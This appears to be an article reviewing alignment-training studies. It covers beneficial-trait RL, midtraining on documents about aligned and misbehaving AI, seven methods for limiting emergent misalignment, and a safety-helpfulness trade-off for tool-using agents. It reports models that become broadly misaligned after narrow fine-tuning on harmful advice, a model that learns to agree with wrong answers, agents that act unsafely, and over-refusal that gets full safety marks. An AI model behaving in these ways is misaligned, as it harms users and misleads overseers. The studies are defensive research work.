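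Another control trained a model on the same trait conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction-following. That model did not significantly improve on any of ten evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. So the gains came from rewarding the traits, though they may also have depended on the conversations.

### The prompted comparison

The compute-matched baseline rules out that more RL of the usual kind would have produced the same gains, but it doesn't rule out that an instruction would have. A prompted baseline rules out that an instruction would have been enough, but leaves open whether more RL would have been.

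The study did not use the 53 evaluations to compare prompting with training, but the researchers tested their helpful and harmful persona prompts on five health and mental health evaluations. These tests happen to provide a four-way comparison, with the compute-matched model in place of the starting model.

| Prompt | Baseline | Trained on traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give careful, helpful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |
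| Give bad medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Give disallowed mental health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |

The helpful prompt raised the baseline's score by 0.088, and training raised it by 0.060. A developer who cared only about these five evaluations could have done better with the prompt than with training. Using both was better still, since the combined gain was almost exactly the sum of the two. Training had a much larger advantage when the prompt asked for harmful answers, as steering did in the tests with hostile users.

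The helpful prompt was written for medicine, and the training covered many other subjects, so the result may not hold on the other evaluations. But it leaves open how much of the 9.1-point gain could have come from prompting with a paragraph about honesty and caution.

Another experiment had no compute-matched baseline. The researchers fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, one that had been through RL on beneficial traits and one with no RL. On a general test of misalignment, the first model's score fell by 0.08 and the second's by 0.36. The researchers accept that any large amount of RL might have given the same protection.

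### Documents about well-behaved AI

An earlier experiment, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, used stories and articles instead of rewards. Midtraining is a stage between a model's original training and its later fine-tuning. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which an AI chooses the aligned action. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which the AI misbehaves, and a third copy skipped midtraining. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

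The three copies did not differ significantly in ability on GPQA Diamond or Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, although the study set no margin for a loss. The effects on alignment faded as the evaluations became less like the documents:

- **Multiple-choice questions about similar situations.** The copy trained on good examples did best and the copy trained on bad examples did worst. The differences were smaller on questions taken from a textbook.
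- **Conversations.** The two copies trained on documents scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the copy that had skipped the stage.
- **Tasks with tools.** On average, the three copies were indistinguishable.

The results on conversations show why the choice of baseline matters. The good examples seem to have helped when the model is compared with the copy that had no midtraining. But they mostly made no difference relative to the copy that had equally many bad examples, so the good behaviour in the documents can't have caused the improvement. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment at all may have made the subject more prominent to the model.

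Scores on all but one of the conversation tests also rose during the later RL, which was not meant to improve alignment. A researcher who compared a model before and after such training could easily attribute the rise to whatever had been added to the data. A compute-matched baseline prevents this error.

Timing may explain why the two OpenAI experiments had such different results. Training on the documents came before RL, which could then override its effects, while the trait conversations were part of RL and were rewarded. Anthropic got better results with documents about its constitution, and the benefits lasted through later RL, so content probably matters too.

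### Seven ways to limit unwanted spread

Training can also spread unwanted behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compares seven ways to limit a trained behaviour to its intended context, using only a small set of examples of good conduct.

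In their first experiment, they trained Qwen3 8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to keep its other answers aligned. The harmful advice stood in for any behaviour that is useful in one place and dangerous elsewhere. In the second, they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on greatest common divisor problems. When users in the training data proposed an answer, it was always correct, so the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. The examples of good conduct showed an assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities.

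| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Adds the good examples to the training data | Too weak; giving them more weight helped but harmed the trained task |
| KL penalty | Penalises changes in the model's probabilities on the good examples | Joint best on medicine, promising on mathematics |
| DPO | Trains on pairs of better and worse answers | Joint best on medicine |
| Matching activations | Penalises changes in the model's activations on the good examples | Promising on mathematics |
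| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each update that would affect the good examples | Best placed on mathematics, with wide margins of error |
| Safe LoRA | Restricts weight changes to directions associated with earlier safety training | Poor |
| O-LoRA | Learns the task and the good conduct in separate add-ons | Poor |

The KL penalty minimises this loss:

loss = task loss + β × average of D_KL( p_θ(y | x) ‖ p₀(y | x) )

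The average is over the questions x in the good examples, and β sets the strength of the penalty. As in context distillation, p₀ refers to the original model and p_θ to the model being trained.

The KL penalty worked much better than mixing, although both used the same examples. Mixing trains the model to reproduce the answers in the data, which another model or a person wrote. Even a perfectly aligned model would have to change to fit those answers, and with about 300 examples it could memorise them. The KL penalty is zero at the start and grows only if the model departs from its original behaviour.

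Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to a question 0.1% of the time, and medical training raises this to 10%, with the probabilities of all other answers falling in proportion. The KL divergence is 0.1 × ln(100) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999), or about 0.37. The mixing loss on the sample answer rises by only about 0.10, and the model can remove that increase by learning that one answer better.

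The quality of the examples probably mattered as well. Some of the "good" answers were good only compared with a worse one, and mixing them in slightly lowered alignment in the medical experiment. DPO trains on the comparison between the two answers, which may be why it did well with the same material.

None of the methods avoided the trade-off, though. Pushing harder for alignment elsewhere generally weakened the behaviour the researchers wanted to keep. Protection also depended on the subject of the good examples. The model stopped agreeing with wrong answers about greatest common divisors only when the examples were about greatest common divisors too. A KL penalty, like a regression check, covers only the cases researchers thought of in advance.

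The choice of data to which researchers apply the penalty also matters. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the task data instead. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5 7B, in per cent. The first two columns are for models trained on harmful legal advice, and the last is for separate models trained on arithmetic with the symbols' meanings swapped.

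| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned legal answers | Correct on altered arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 25.3 | 22.7 | 30.0 |
| KL penalty on task data | 2.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| 5% random safe data | 2.3 | 21.2 | 28.5 |
| 5% selected safe data | 0.8 | 21.7 | 36.1 |

The penalty limited the spread of misalignment but stopped the model from learning the altered arithmetic at all, because the original model would hardly ever give the right answers. It did no harm on a more realistic task, questions in Faroese. Azarbal and colleagues avoided the problem by applying the penalty only to examples of good conduct, so the model could still change on the task.

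Kaczér and colleagues also had far more success with mixing. They used about 270 safe examples per run, similar to the number in the other study, but drew them from a broad collection of harmless requests. In an appendix, Azarbal and colleagues report that a more varied set of safety examples worked better.

### Safety against helpfulness in agents

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found a trade-off between safety and helpfulness that training on both did not remove. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but easy to carry out dangerously. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient without saying how much. Qwen2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it. After safety training, it asked what the dose should be.

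A grader scores safety and helpfulness separately from 0 to 3. The table gives typical scores.

| What the agent does | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Points out what is missing and offers clear options | 3 | 2 |
| Gathers information, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |

Plaut used DPO to train four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for safety, for helpfulness, for one after the other, or for both together. When helpfulness training followed safety training, 84% of the safety gain remained. But the more a model gained in safety, the more it lost in helpfulness, and the results lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.77). The change in one score therefore accounts for 77% of the variation in the other, though R² doesn't show how much helpfulness a model loses for each point of safety, which depends on the line's slope. Training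 for both goals together gave a result on the same line.

Safety and helpfulness do not always follow the line. In the training examples, the two scores were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01), and some agents did well on both. GPT-5.1, for instance, scored 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness. Phi 4, one of the four trained models, scored 1.74 and 2.69 before training. The four models were trained on examples of behaviour that was both safe and helpful, but did not learn it. Plaut notes that the joint training had far fewer usable examples, which may be part of the reason.

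### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. ToolEmu gives a refusal full marks for safety and none for helpfulness, so a model that becomes indiscriminately more cautious scores higher on safety and lower on helpfulness. Science questions and programming tasks rarely involve that trade-off. The closest measure in the OpenAI study is the refusal rate in everyday conversations, which got worse. But the trained model also asked fewer unnecessary questions and gave better health advice, so it can't have become more cautious in every respect.

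The training data differed too. OpenAI's traits included being useful within tight limits and taking the initiative on unclear tasks, so the training partly rewarded helpfulness. The other 95% of the data continued to train ordinary abilities, much as the pretraining text did in InstructGPT. Azarbal and colleagues had a few hundred examples to counter data that trained the model in the opposite direction. Covering many subjects seems to matter less, since training on the health conversations alone worked well.

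The training method may matter as much as the data. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that RL preserved a model's other abilities better than fine-tuning on example answers, even when both reached the same score on the new task. RL trains on the model's own attempts, so it tends to reach a solution close to the original behaviour. In the same paper, KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted the losses elsewhere (R² = 0.71 for language models). *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relation, with a correlation of 0.52 (R² of about 0.27). OpenAI used RL to train the beneficial traits, whereas Plaut used DPO on transcripts written mostly by other models.

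Model size is the hardest explanation to assess. The studies that found clear trade-offs used models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at identifying when caution is needed. But GPT-5.1 was also trained differently from Plaut's four models, so its good scores don't isolate the effect of size. None of these studies varied size, data and method separately.

A prompted baseline would also help here. Plaut's four original models could attempt the same tasks with an instruction to look up missing information before acting. If the instruction raised their scores on both measures, the trade-off would be a failure of the training, not a limit of small models.
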